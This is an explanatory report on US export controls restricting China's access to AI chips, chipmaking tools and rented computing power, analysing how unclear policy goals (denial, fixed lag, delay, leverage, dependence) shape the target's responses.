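# How Unclear Goals Behind AI Technology Restrictions Shape Rivals' Responses

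## What AI technology restrictions cover and how they work

AI technology restrictions are laws and regulations by which one state limits another's access to the hardware, software and computing power needed to build artificial intelligence. Most are export controls, which require a company to get its own government's permission before selling certain goods to certain buyers abroad. The best-known are those the United States has applied to China since October 2022 and has revised many times. China has its own controls, chiefly on minerals and the technology for processing them. In this report, the restrictor is the state that imposes a restriction, and the target is the state whose access it limits.

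When a restriction is announced, the target government usually does not know how long it will last or how far it will go. If access returns in two years, companies may get by on stockpiled chips. If access never returns, or if next year's restrictions cover chipmaking tools as well as chips, the government has good reason to start funding a domestic industry at once, because chip factories and their suppliers take years to build. The published rules rarely resolve this uncertainty, but they do specify which goods need permission, at what level of performance, for which buyers and under what law, so the government has to start its planning there.

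### What the controls cover

Developers train an AI model by gradually adjusting billions of numbers inside it as it processes enormous amounts of text or other data. Running the finished model, called inference, uses the same kind of arithmetic, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. AI chips are processors that do thousands of these multiplications at once. The American company Nvidia designs the most widely used AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. Leading models need thousands of chips linked together, so the speed of the links matters as well as the speed of the chips.

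Chip restrictions raise the cost of AI development more than they prevent it. A developer without the best chips can use a larger number of slower ones, which takes more electricity, floor space and engineering time. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the US rules of 2022 to 2024 from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the failure to allow for this as one of two critical oversights in the first round of rules.

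High-bandwidth memory addresses a different bottleneck. A processor can only multiply numbers that have reached it, and processors have sped up faster than the memory that supplies them. High-bandwidth memory is a vertical stack of memory chips placed right beside the processor, with thousands of connections running through the stack. CSIS puts the gain at more than 130-fold, from 25 gigabytes a second for conventional memory to 3.35 terabytes, though this comparison is generous because it sets a single ordinary memory module against all the stacks on one high-end Nvidia chip. Nvidia, AMD and Huawei all rely on high-bandwidth memory for their main AI chips. A government restricting sales has very few sellers to watch, since three companies shared the whole market in 2023: SK Hynix with 53 percent, Samsung with 38 and Micron with 9.

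Besides limiting which chips and memory a target can buy, the restrictions cover the chipmaking tools and design software it would need to make its own. Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. Other machines deposit and etch thin layers of material or inspect the result, and the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are among their main suppliers. Design software is restricted because no engineer can lay out billions of transistors by hand. The US rules also cover the components a Chinese firm would need to build chipmaking machines itself.

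Tool controls have gaps too. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor, well past the 14/16-nanometre line in the US rules (smaller numbers mean newer generations). SMIC, the Chinese firm that made the processor, had no extreme ultraviolet machines, so it used older deep ultraviolet ones and split each fine pattern into several coarser exposures, as TSMC had done for its own early 7-nanometre chips. A ban on chips hurts as soon as stocks run down, whereas a ban on tools mainly affects factories that would have opened years later.

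Developers commonly rent time on clusters in distant data centres instead of buying chips, and a Chinese company can train a model on chips in a third country that it never imports. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) point out that rentals should be easier to police than shipments, because cloud companies already meter each customer's use for billing and can cut a customer off at any time. But they found that renting had become the easiest way around the chip controls, with reports of Chinese-linked users hiding behind intermediaries.

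### Thresholds, licences and lists

US rules rely on technical thresholds above which an export needs a licence. For AI chips the main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, has a TPP of just under 2,400.

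In 2022 a chip needed a licence for sale to China if its total processing performance (TPP) was at least 4,800 and its links to other chips ran at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia slowed the links on two of its chips, renamed them the A800 and H800, and kept selling to China. In 2023 officials dropped the link test and added one for performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. A chip with a TPP of at least 4,800 then needed a licence regardless of its link speed, and one with a TPP of at least 1,600 needed a licence if its performance density was high enough. Nvidia's H20 fell just outside the new limits. Engineers can design chips to fall just short of any numerical threshold. A threshold also stays fixed until officials amend it, while the frontier, the best technology available to the restrictor, advances.

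A threshold determines which sales need a licence, but the review policy determines how officials judge the applications. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the exporter gives them a reason not to. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each sale on its facts, with no default. The policy also affects whether exporters apply at all. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, expected about 100 more applications a year solely because its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Counting refusals therefore underestimates the effect of a presumption of denial, because some exporters never apply.

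Licences can also carry conditions that restrict things a performance threshold cannot, such as the number of chips sold. The same H200 rule covers only chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. A seller may ship to China no more than half as many units of a product as it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use them remotely. Chips above the limits stay under a presumption of denial.

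The Entity List restricts named foreign companies. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed company American goods, often including goods that anyone else in the same country could buy freely, and the Bureau of Industry and Security usually refuses. Related companies that are not on the list can escape these restrictions. CSIS identifies three firms linked to Huawei, SwaySure, PXT and Qingdao Si'En, that operated with few or no restrictions until the bureau listed them and well over a hundred others in December 2024. Some controls also depend on where a company is headquartered. In May 2026, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company even if its data centre is outside China.

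The other restrictions would have little force without the foreign direct product rule. Export law normally applies to goods that leave the country. Under this rule, the United States also claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses these, so a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan can need a licence from Washington. The United States can also control foreign products that contain American parts. Products with only a small share of American parts are usually exempt, but officials cut the permitted share to zero for advanced lithography machines in 2023, and CSIS describes a 2024 provision under which a single American chip can be enough to bring foreign-made equipment under US control. Allied governments have adopted their own restrictions. The Netherlands, for example, agreed in 2023 to limit exports of the more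 advanced deep ultraviolet lithography machines.

Restrictions are harder to enforce on chips, which are small and sell by the million, than on chipmaking machines, which are heavy, few in number and hard to install without the maker's help. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes two cases involving chips. Huawei reportedly used shell companies to get TSMC to make about two million pieces for its AI processors, and three men now face charges in Singapore over $390 million worth of servers containing banned Nvidia chips. Both cases came to light by chance, so they are little help in estimating the total traffic.

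### A law without an expiry date

The rules rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the U.S. Code, "the President shall control" the export, re-export and in-country transfer of items under US jurisdiction, and the congressional audit office GAO adds that the president must do this mainly through the Commerce Department. The act has no end date, and *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), from the law firm Akin Gump, called it the permanent statutory authority for the export regulations. *Export control reform 2.0* (2018), from the law firm Hogan Lovells, stressed how large a change this was, since presidents had run the system by executive order for nearly 20 years after the previous statute lapsed.

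A target government could easily read too much into the statute's permanence. Congress does not need to vote for controls to continue, but the Commerce Department can remove any particular control quickly. The act allows the department to change its rules without the usual notice and public comment, and the department has used this freedom to loosen controls as well as tighten them. It can also leave a rule in place without enforcing it. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. That May, the department announced that it would not enforce the rule, which remained formally in place, unenforced, until November 2026.

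None of the main chip rules since 2022 came with an end date either. One of the few firm dates in the system is 10 January 2027, when a suspended restriction will return unless officials act again. That rule, issued in September 2025, extended the Entity List to companies in which listed firms hold at least half the shares. Officials suspended it that November for a year, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to the January date.

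### The sequence of measures, and where access stands

- **2018 to 2020:** The United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE for about three months in 2018, put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and added SMIC in December 2020.
- **October 2022:** The Commerce Department imposed licence requirements on exports to China of advanced chips and of the equipment for making them.
- **October 2023:** With the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the department rewrote the chip thresholds and extended licence requirements to some 40 more countries.
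- **December 2024:** The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) widened the reach over foreign-made tools, and the department brought high-bandwidth memory under control.
- **April to July 2025:** The US government told Nvidia in April that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and in July it promised to grant the licences.
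- **January 2026:** The department moved the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- **November 2026:** With the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the department began to require a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres, anywhere in the world, that supply Chinese companies with significant computing power.

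Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a clear long-term trend towards wider controls, though "in fits and starts". That seems right for the scope of the rules, but the level of chip that Chinese companies may legally buy fell in April 2025 and rose well above its earlier level in January 2026.

As of early December 2026, a Chinese company needs permission from both the US and Chinese governments to buy Nvidia's H200 chip. The United States has approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. China restricts the imports, and about 600,000 of the chips are in Hong Kong awaiting its approval, according to Reuters reporting carried in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was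 no longer shipping these chips to China, but she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Export licence applications for Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips still face a presumption of denial, and the controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking tools remain in force. Restrictions are also tightening on rented computing power, and data centres abroad that already supply large amounts of it to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

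## Permanent denial, fixed lag and temporary delay

US rules specify which chips a Chinese company may buy today, but whether a domestic supplier is worth funding depends on how the permitted level will change as the technology improves. A government that wants to deny the technology permanently will change that level differently from one that wants to stay a few years ahead or one that only wants a temporary delay.

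Let F(t) be the frontier at time t, in whatever unit the control uses (for AI chips, mostly total processing performance, or TPP). Let L(t) be the best technology that the target may legally buy at that time. Each goal implies a rule for L(t):

- Permanent denial means that L(t) = c at every date. The restrictor picks a level c and keeps the cap there with no end date, so the gap grows as the frontier moves.
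- A fixed lag of k years means that L(t) = F(t − k). The target may buy today what was the best technology k years ago, and the cap rises along with the frontier.
- A temporary delay means that L(t) = c until a time T, and L(t) = F(t) afterwards. T can be a calendar date or the day on which some condition comes true.

Suppose the frontier doubles every two years and stands at 4 when the control starts. Officials set the cap at 1, the frontier's level four years earlier.

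| Years since the start | Frontier | Cap under denial | Cap under a four-year lag | Cap under a delay ending in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 6 | 32 | 1 | 8 | 32 |

On the day the control starts, the three caps are identical. A Chinese planner could not tell from the regulation which goal lay behind it unless officials had written a schedule or an end date into the text. By year 2, officials who wanted a fixed lag would have doubled the cap, so whether it has doubled gives the target some evidence about that goal. The caps for denial and delay stay identical until the delay ends. If the delay depends on a condition and has no date, the target may never be able to tell the two apart, because permanent denial looks the same as a delay that has not ended yet.

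A fixed lag would be harder to spot in practice than in the table, because the cap stays flat between amendments, as it would under permanent denial.

The difference between permanent denial and a fixed lag matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to build a domestic chip. In year 4, a domestic level 3 chip would be three times as good as anything customers could import under denial. Under the four-year lag, they could import a level 4 chip, and the domestic one would struggle to find buyers.

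How far behind the target falls also depends on how the gap is measured. Under the four-year lag, the frontier stays four times as high as the cap, but the absolute gap grows from 3 to 6 to 12. Under denial, the ratio grows from 4 to 16 in four years, and the target goes from four years behind to eight. A fixed lag in years keeps the ratio constant only while the frontier grows at a steady percentage rate. If the frontier began to double every year, a cap four years behind would be a sixteenth of the frontier within four years, instead of a quarter.

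### How actual caps have moved

The best-documented fixed lag is one that the US government denied was its goal. In March 2001, the Commerce Department's under secretary for export administration told GAO that the United States used its controls to keep Chinese chipmakers at least two generations, then about three to four years, behind the commercial state of the art. This practice was not written down in the export regulations or anywhere else. After reading about it in a draft of GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), the Departments of Commerce, Defense and State all replied that it was not the goal of US policy, but Commerce's comments also confirmed that the department kept certain exports two generations behind the state of the art.

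The lag also failed to hold. Chinese factories were seven to ten years behind American ones in 1986 and two years behind or less by 2002. GAO found that the United States approved most licences, and that American, European and Japanese firms had all sold China equipment for making chips less than two generations behind the leaders. So the target does not necessarily end up at L(t). Its actual level is the higher of L(t) and D(t), the best technology it can make itself or buy from someone else. The restrictor directly sets only L(t).

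A cap can also rise when nobody intends a fixed lag. Between 1993 and January 2002, US presidents revised the performance threshold for exporting computers seven times, raising it nearly a thousandfold, according to a second GAO report of 2002, also titled *Export Controls*. A cap that kept pace with a frontier doubling every two years would have risen sixteenfold in that time. The government justified the last increase by saying that companies in many countries would soon be selling machines of that power. GAO checked with the ten manufacturers that the government had named and found that only Unisys was making them. Officials were giving up control over what they thought buyers could get anyway, so the threshold was following their estimate of D(t) and not F(t − k), though a Chinese buyer would have seen the limit rise in either case.

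Caps can also stay flat through neglect. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, points out in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that the October 2022 rules set the threshold for advanced processors at 16/14 nanometres when leading manufacturers were already producing at 7 and 5. He blames slow government and the lack of any clear definition of "advanced", and suggests moving the threshold to 3 or 2 nanometres. He may be right, but a policy of permanent denial would also leave the threshold unchanged for years while the industry advanced, so a Chinese planner has no obvious way to tell whether the delay is deliberate.

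The closest thing to a temporary delay in recent American legislation is the Senate's *SAFE Chips Act of 2025*, a bill six senators introduced that December. It would require the Commerce Department to deny every licence for AI chips above set performance limits, including a TPP of 4,800, if the buyer is in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The department could not change the limits for 30 months. After that, it could change them if a government committee approved by majority vote and Congress received a briefing first.

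The bill's restrictions would not lift automatically at month 30, though. That would be the earliest date at which officials may reconsider them, whereas a delay as defined here sets the latest date at which access returns. The bill's lead sponsor, Senator Pete Ricketts, also said that it would help American companies "widen our compute lead exponentially", according to his press release, *Ricketts, Coons Introduce SAFE Chips Act* (2025). An exponentially growing gap fits the denial column of the table.

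### The largest possible lead

American officials have also described a goal that fits none of these rules. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022) that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. In the notation above, this means maximizing the difference between F(t) and the target's actual level, which gives no formula for L(t).

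Seeking the largest possible lead differs from permanent denial because no cap on the target is low enough. A restrictor that fears what the target could do above level c gains nothing by halving a cap that already keeps the target below c, but one that wants the largest lead would halve it whenever the drawbacks seemed bearable. This goal also differs from a fixed lag, which has a size the restrictor regards as sufficient, and from a temporary delay, which has a date when a smaller lead becomes acceptable.

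The same goal can even call for selling more. In year 4 of the example, the frontier is at 16. If a cap of 1 drives the target to build its own chips at level 6, the lead is 10. If the restrictor instead sells level 4 chips, and these take enough customers from the target's own manufacturers that those manufacturers only reach level 3, the target is at level 4 and the lead is 12. The numbers are invented, but American officials have disagreed about whether to sell more. Some, such as the White House AI adviser David Sacks, supported sales of older chips, arguing that refusing them pushes Chinese industry to replace American hardware. Two officials who both want the largest lead can therefore recommend opposite caps if they disagree about how strongly the target's industry responds.

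For the same reason, tightening is weak evidence of a restrictor's goal. A restrictor would have dropped the link-speed test in 2023 whether it wanted to close a loophole in a constant cap or widen its lead as much as possible.

### Other goals behind the same cap

All the goals so far concern how advanced the target's technology is. Governments also withhold technology for reasons that have little to do with this, and the resulting cap can look exactly the same while it is in force. Asking what would make the restrictor lift the cap helps tell these goals apart.

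Some restrictors want to keep technology only from the target's armed forces and would let civilian buyers have the most advanced versions. The US regulations that GAO examined in 2002 took roughly this form: officials were to approve sales to China unless the goods would make a direct and significant contribution to activities such as electronic or antisubmarine warfare. Such a rule depends on knowing where the goods end up, but American officials had not carried out any checks on exported chipmaking equipment in the previous five years. A restrictor that cannot tell military users from civilian ones will be tempted to limit what all buyers can get. American officials have justified broad controls by pointing to China's policy of putting civilian technology to military use. For a Chinese cloud company, such controls are hard to distinguish from permanent denial.

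Leverage differs because the restrictor wants something in exchange. Harrison's *Key issues in economic warfare* separates coercive sanctions, which are conditional (if you do this, we will do that), from constraining ones, which weaken an adversary whatever it does. Under leverage, unlike permanent denial, a concession can restore access. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that Washington had eased its restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip as part of a deal over rare earths, The Hill reported. That would make the chip a source of leverage, at least for that month. Leverage works like a delay in which the target chooses T. But the target can only choose if it knows the condition, so a restrictor seeking leverage has good reason to state its terms, while one that intends denial loses little by staying vague.

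Punishment responds to something the target has already done. The restrictor cares about the harm it inflicts, so it may withhold goods of little technical importance, and it may stop once it thinks the penalty is sufficient. The Commerce Department ended its 2018 cutoff of ZTE once the company had paid a fine and replaced its management. A government described as a strategic rival probably cannot end restrictions by accepting a penalty, as a company can.

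A restrictor that wants to keep the target dependent on its products has to go on selling them. In August 2025 Representative John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, urged the Commerce Department to let China buy chips only slightly better than the best it could make in quantity. He opposed limits tied to American technology, such as selling China "our fourth best chip", which would be a fixed lag counted in products instead of years. In April 2026 he turned the idea into a House bill, the *SCALE Act*. Its policy section states that foreign adversaries should "remain reliant" on American and allied suppliers, and that American chips should crowd out the adversaries' own.

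Under the bill, the Commerce Department would reset the cap every year at no more than 110 percent of the best Chinese-made chip, or L(t) ≤ 1.1 × D(t), where D(t) covers domestic production only. A Chinese chip would count only if its makers produced enough to meet a quarter of demand for AI hardware in the restricted countries. If no chip qualified, Commerce would refuse all sales. The cap could not fall from one year to the next unless the department certified a specific security threat. If the best Chinese chip went from level 1 to level 2 in two years, the cap would go from 1.1 to 2.2, which could look like a fixed lag if observed only once. Unlike a fixed lag, though, the cap would stall if Chinese progress stalled, however fast the American frontier moved.

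The bill creates an awkward incentive, because China could get better American chips only by first mass-producing better ones of its own. The bill is meant to offset this by letting imports take customers from Chinese manufacturers. But Chinese buyers could not count on imports, because the bill sets an upper limit on sales and does not require anyone to approve them.

The bill also limits quantity. Officials would presume denial for any sale that took the restricted countries' total AI hardware above 5 percent of the American total. Moolenaar's letter had proposed 10 percent for China and also called for an "ever-widening gap". With a constant percentage, the gap widens in absolute terms but not as a ratio. At 5 percent, the restricted countries would be more than eight years behind if American computing power doubled every two years, and a little over four years behind if it doubled every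 year.

### Mastanduno's four strategies

Scholars of the Cold War sorted restrictions by purpose long before AI chips existed. The best-known scheme is that of the political scientist Michael Mastanduno (1985), in *Strategies of Economic Containment*, a study of US trade with the Soviet Union. Its four strategies line up with the goals above as follows:

| Strategy | What the restrictor does | What it hopes to achieve | Closest goal |
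|---|---|---|---|
| Economic warfare | Withholds a wide range of goods, civilian ones included | A weaker economy, and so a weaker military | Permanent denial, applied broadly |
| Strategic embargo | Withholds goods of military importance and sells the rest | Slower progress in weapons | Denial or a fixed lag, on a shorter list |
| Tactical linkage | Grants or withdraws trade as events unfold | A particular concession | Leverage |
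| Structural linkage | Builds up trade over many years | A rival with a lasting stake in good relations | Dependence, in a friendlier form than the SCALE Act's |

The scheme sorts restrictions by purpose and breadth but leaves open how the cap moves over time, most clearly for the strategic embargo. If the goal is to have better weapons than the rival, the cap can rise as the restrictor's own forces move on, because the older technology becomes safe to sell. But if the danger begins at a particular level, such as the computing power needed for some weapon design, the cap should not move, because that level stays dangerous however old the technology gets. Much of the argument over AI chips is about which of these is true of AI.

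Mastanduno uses chips to illustrate the difference between economic warfare and a strategic embargo. In 1982 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union could probably make enough basic integrated circuits for its armed forces but not for its whole economy. A strategic embargo would have let American companies sell the circuits, because the Soviet military did not need American ones. Economic warfare would have blocked the sales in order to hold back the whole economy. Even a strategic embargo would have withheld the know-how for making the circuits if Soviet engineers could have used it to make more advanced military ones.

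By this test the present US controls look more like an embargo, since China can still buy most ordinary chips but not the most advanced ones or the tools for making them. But AI chips serve banks, hospitals and online shops as well as armies, so a ban that officials intend as an embargo will also slow the civilian economy. Mastanduno now uses the harsher term, economic warfare. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *The New Normal of US-China Economic Warfare*, expect "a long, grinding campaign of economic warfare" with unintended harm to the United States and less willing allies.

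Tor Egil Førland's *'Economic Warfare' and 'Strategic Goods'* (1991) treats economic warfare as a continuum of policies that weaken the economic base of an adversary's power, and a strategic embargo as one means of conducting it. The same embargo could also serve a narrower wish to control military goods. If Førland is right, we cannot tell which goal a restrictor has from its list of banned goods. Førland also argues that the Western allies, who coordinated their Cold War controls through a committee known as CoCom, meant to weaken Soviet military capabilities and never to make Soviet leaders change their conduct. It is therefore misleading to judge those controls as sanctions that failed to extract concessions.

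Officials at the time did distinguish between degrees of restriction. In November 1950 the American diplomat Troy Perkins wrote that applying Soviet-level controls to China and cutting off its petroleum would still not amount to "all-out American economic warfare", as quoted in ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America*. Perkins thought that would take a complete embargo on Chinese goods.

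Later work adds the possibility that the restrictor is not trying to hold the rival back. *US economic statecraft and great power competition* (2022) distinguishes containing a rival from competing with it, and divides each into an economic and a technological version. In this framework, Washington's choice depends on how its officials see the rival's economic strengths and the kind of security threat it poses. In the 1980s Japan was a formidable competitor in chips but also an ally. The United States pressed it into limiting its exports, revaluing its currency and signing semiconductor trade agreements, but never subjected it to anything like CoCom or the Entity List. With China, the framework explains why Washington has used containment against particular companies without trying to separate the two economies.

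A country can widen its lead by slowing its rival or by advancing faster itself. The 2022 speech that set the goal of the largest possible lead also praised $52 billion in new funding for American chip manufacturing and research, which would widen the gap even if the United States put no limits on sales to China. The Commerce Department distributes most of that money and also decides on export licences.

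## Why the goal stays unclear: what US officials have said

American officials have repeatedly explained the controls on China since 2022, in speeches, interviews, regulations and press releases. Most of these statements are clear enough on their own, but together they imply several different goals, and officials have rarely withdrawn one goal when they put forward another.

Goal ambiguity means that the target cannot tell from words, law or practice which goal a restriction serves. Sometimes a government never states a goal, as with the two-generation lag of 2001, which American officials applied without writing it into any regulation. Sometimes officials state different goals at the same time, or a new administration keeps its predecessor's rules and uses them for another purpose. Officials can also agree that they want to be ahead without saying how far ahead is enough or what would have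 to happen for the controls to end. A government may also be vague on purpose, to keep its freedom to tighten the controls later or to have something to trade. This is hard to prove because the officials have no reason to admit it. In the US case, there is much more evidence that officials disagree than that they are hiding an agreed plan.

A target can also be unsure whether the restrictor is able to achieve its goal, or willing to keep trying despite its own losses. These doubts about capability and resolve can exist even when the goal is obvious. When the first Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, its wish to cut the company off was plain. But many suppliers went on selling, arguing that goods shipped from outside the United States were not American exports. Gregory Allen of CSIS told the news magazine The Wire China that there was a "massive gap" between the pain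 officials had promised and the pain they inflicted. Huawei therefore had good reason to doubt Washington's capability.

### A lead without a size

In a speech on 16 September 2022, Jake Sullivan said the United States had followed a "sliding scale" under which it only needed to stay "a couple of generations ahead". That is a fixed lag, and Sullivan said it was no longer enough for foundational technologies such as advanced chips. He called instead for "as large of a lead as possible".

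President Biden had already approved the controls by early 2022, according to The Wire China, which interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials. In August the government privately told Nvidia that it needed licences for its two best chips, because officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could get the newer one, the H100. Biden told his team to "use a scalpel" on the controls, but to "go for the jugular" in the broader economic and technological competition with China. The two instructions may have made sense to his team, since one concerned a single policy tool and the other the whole competition, but outsiders had only the rules to go by. Doug O'Laughlin of the consultancy SemiAnalysis, who had not expected the United States to stop selling AI chips to China altogether, called it "a strangling".

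Reassurances followed in 2023. Sullivan called the approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strict limits on a few technologies. In April Janet Yellen, then Treasury secretary, said at Johns Hopkins University that the measures were not meant to give the United States an economic advantage or to stifle China's modernization. A week later, at the Brookings Institution, Sullivan said the controls would stay focused on technology that could tilt the military balance. Both statements were assurances, meaning promises that a restriction will stay limited or will end if stated conditions are met. But they addressed only how many technologies the controls would cover, not how long the controls would last or whether the limits would rise as chips improved. Triolo doubts that the yard was ever small, because officials had also described biotechnology, quantum computing and green technology as national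 security concerns.

Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, came closest to putting a date on the policy. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, written after the October 2023 rules, quotes her calling it "a grand vision" and saying that in "five or six years" the government would have achieved a lot of it. She was saying when officials hoped to see results and gave no date for access to return, though her timeline could be mistaken for a temporary delay.

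Raimondo's Commerce Department also wanted a higher limit than the rest of the government. While officials were rewriting the chip thresholds in 2023, Commerce proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800. The other three agencies involved and the White House rejected the idea, The Wire China reported. In December 2024, Raimondo said that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand". That month, her department put export controls on high-bandwidth memory and extended its controls over foreign-made tools.

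### Dominance and bargaining in 2025

The Biden administration did write a lag into one of its rules, though not for China. The AI Diffusion Rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025) would have capped the number of advanced chips that most countries could import. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it as an attempt to balance controlling a sensitive technology against promoting American exports. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the objective as keeping these middle-tier countries at least a generation behind the frontier. The rule set the frontier at models that take 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, ten times the level of GPT-4 and its contemporaries.

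About 150 countries fell into this tier, many of them friendly to the United States. The rule left the much stricter existing block on China in place, as Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* pointed out. Officials evidently knew how to write a rule that imposed only a lag, so a Chinese planner could reasonably conclude that they wanted something harsher for China.

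The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025 and promised a replacement "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. On the same day, the Commerce Department warned that anyone using advanced Chinese chips, including some of Huawei's Ascend processors, risked violating US export controls and could go to prison. Until then the controls had mostly kept American technology out of Chinese hands, but this warning also threatened the market for the chips China was developing as substitutes.

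The White House released its AI Action Plan that July, calling for the US to deny adversaries advanced computing power and export American AI systems to friendly countries. The same month, during trade talks with Beijing, the administration promised Nvidia the H20 licences. By August the arrangement gave the US government a 15 percent cut. Sullivan, who had left office, told The Wire China that strong controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment "should not be up for negotiation".

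Some of the officials the magazine interviewed denied that the H20 decision was a deliberate change of strategy. They said the National Security Council and other bodies that used to drive export policy had lost much of their staff, which left decisions to the president. "Imagine trying to build a nonproliferation regime with no physicists," one said. Yet in the same weeks the administration tightened other controls, announcing on 29 August that Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix would need individual licences to ship equipment to their own Chinese factories. An outside observer could easily see these decisions as a plan to keep China dependent on American hardware by selling it chips while withholding the tools to make them, even if the officials are right that there was no plan.

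The conditions in the H200 rule of January 2026 also point to several goals. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires that the chips go to non-military users, which suggests concern about the Chinese armed forces. Exporters must also certify that American customers have enough of the product and that making chips for China will not use factory capacity those customers need. These last two conditions have more to do with protecting the American lead.

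Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the administration simultaneously raised tariffs on chips of the same performance, to 25 percent. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and an American laboratory has to test each shipment before it goes to China, so the tariff in effect lets the government charge for the sales. The rule sets a performance ceiling, but officials gave no schedule for raising it.

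### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore lawfully train a model in Malaysia on chips that Nvidia could not ship to Shanghai. The department announced a rule narrowing this exception on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later.

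Its main provision covers advanced chips sent to data centres anywhere in the world. The sender needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will supply significant computing power to a company with its headquarters, or its parent company's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. An H200 chip has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s, far fewer than developers use to train leading models. Chinese companies may still rent smaller amounts.

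Several details make the threshold harder to avoid:

- Data centres whose operators network them to work as one count as one, so an operator cannot split a customer's work between sites to stay under the limit.
- The rule also covers chips that a data centre already owns. If it starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, it needs a licence, even if the original purchase was legal.
- Chips remain under control after a manufacturer builds them into a foreign product, however small their share of its value.

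Officials will review applications case by case. The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. The Bureau of Industry and Security sees no comparable security threat in these systems.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The bureau warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower standing in the US control system.

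Chip factories already have to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted data-centre chip, and the rule leaves them fewer ways to show otherwise. The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including a control on the weights of AI models, the numbers that a developer sets during training.

The department issued all this as an interim final rule, which took effect before the public could comment. Agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies, as Johnson (2026) notes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

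The department's documents state different aims. The press release from its Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the rule as a way to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. A rule with that purpose only makes the existing cap work, so the goal could equally be denial, a lag or a delay.

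The regulation is more ambitious. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the restrictions "will undermine the ability" of companies from the listed countries to train advanced models on American chips. The bureau gave a military reason, that such models could help develop weapons or support cyber-espionage. But it also means to hold back civilian companies, and undermining their training sounds more like permanent denial than closing a loophole.

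The press release also describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, although the Commerce Department issued it. The previous week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that authorities suspect of diverting chips to China. Didi Tang of the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* that President Trump acknowledged the tension between the departments on the day of the announcement. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. Trump left for Asia that day, expecting to meet Xi Jinping.

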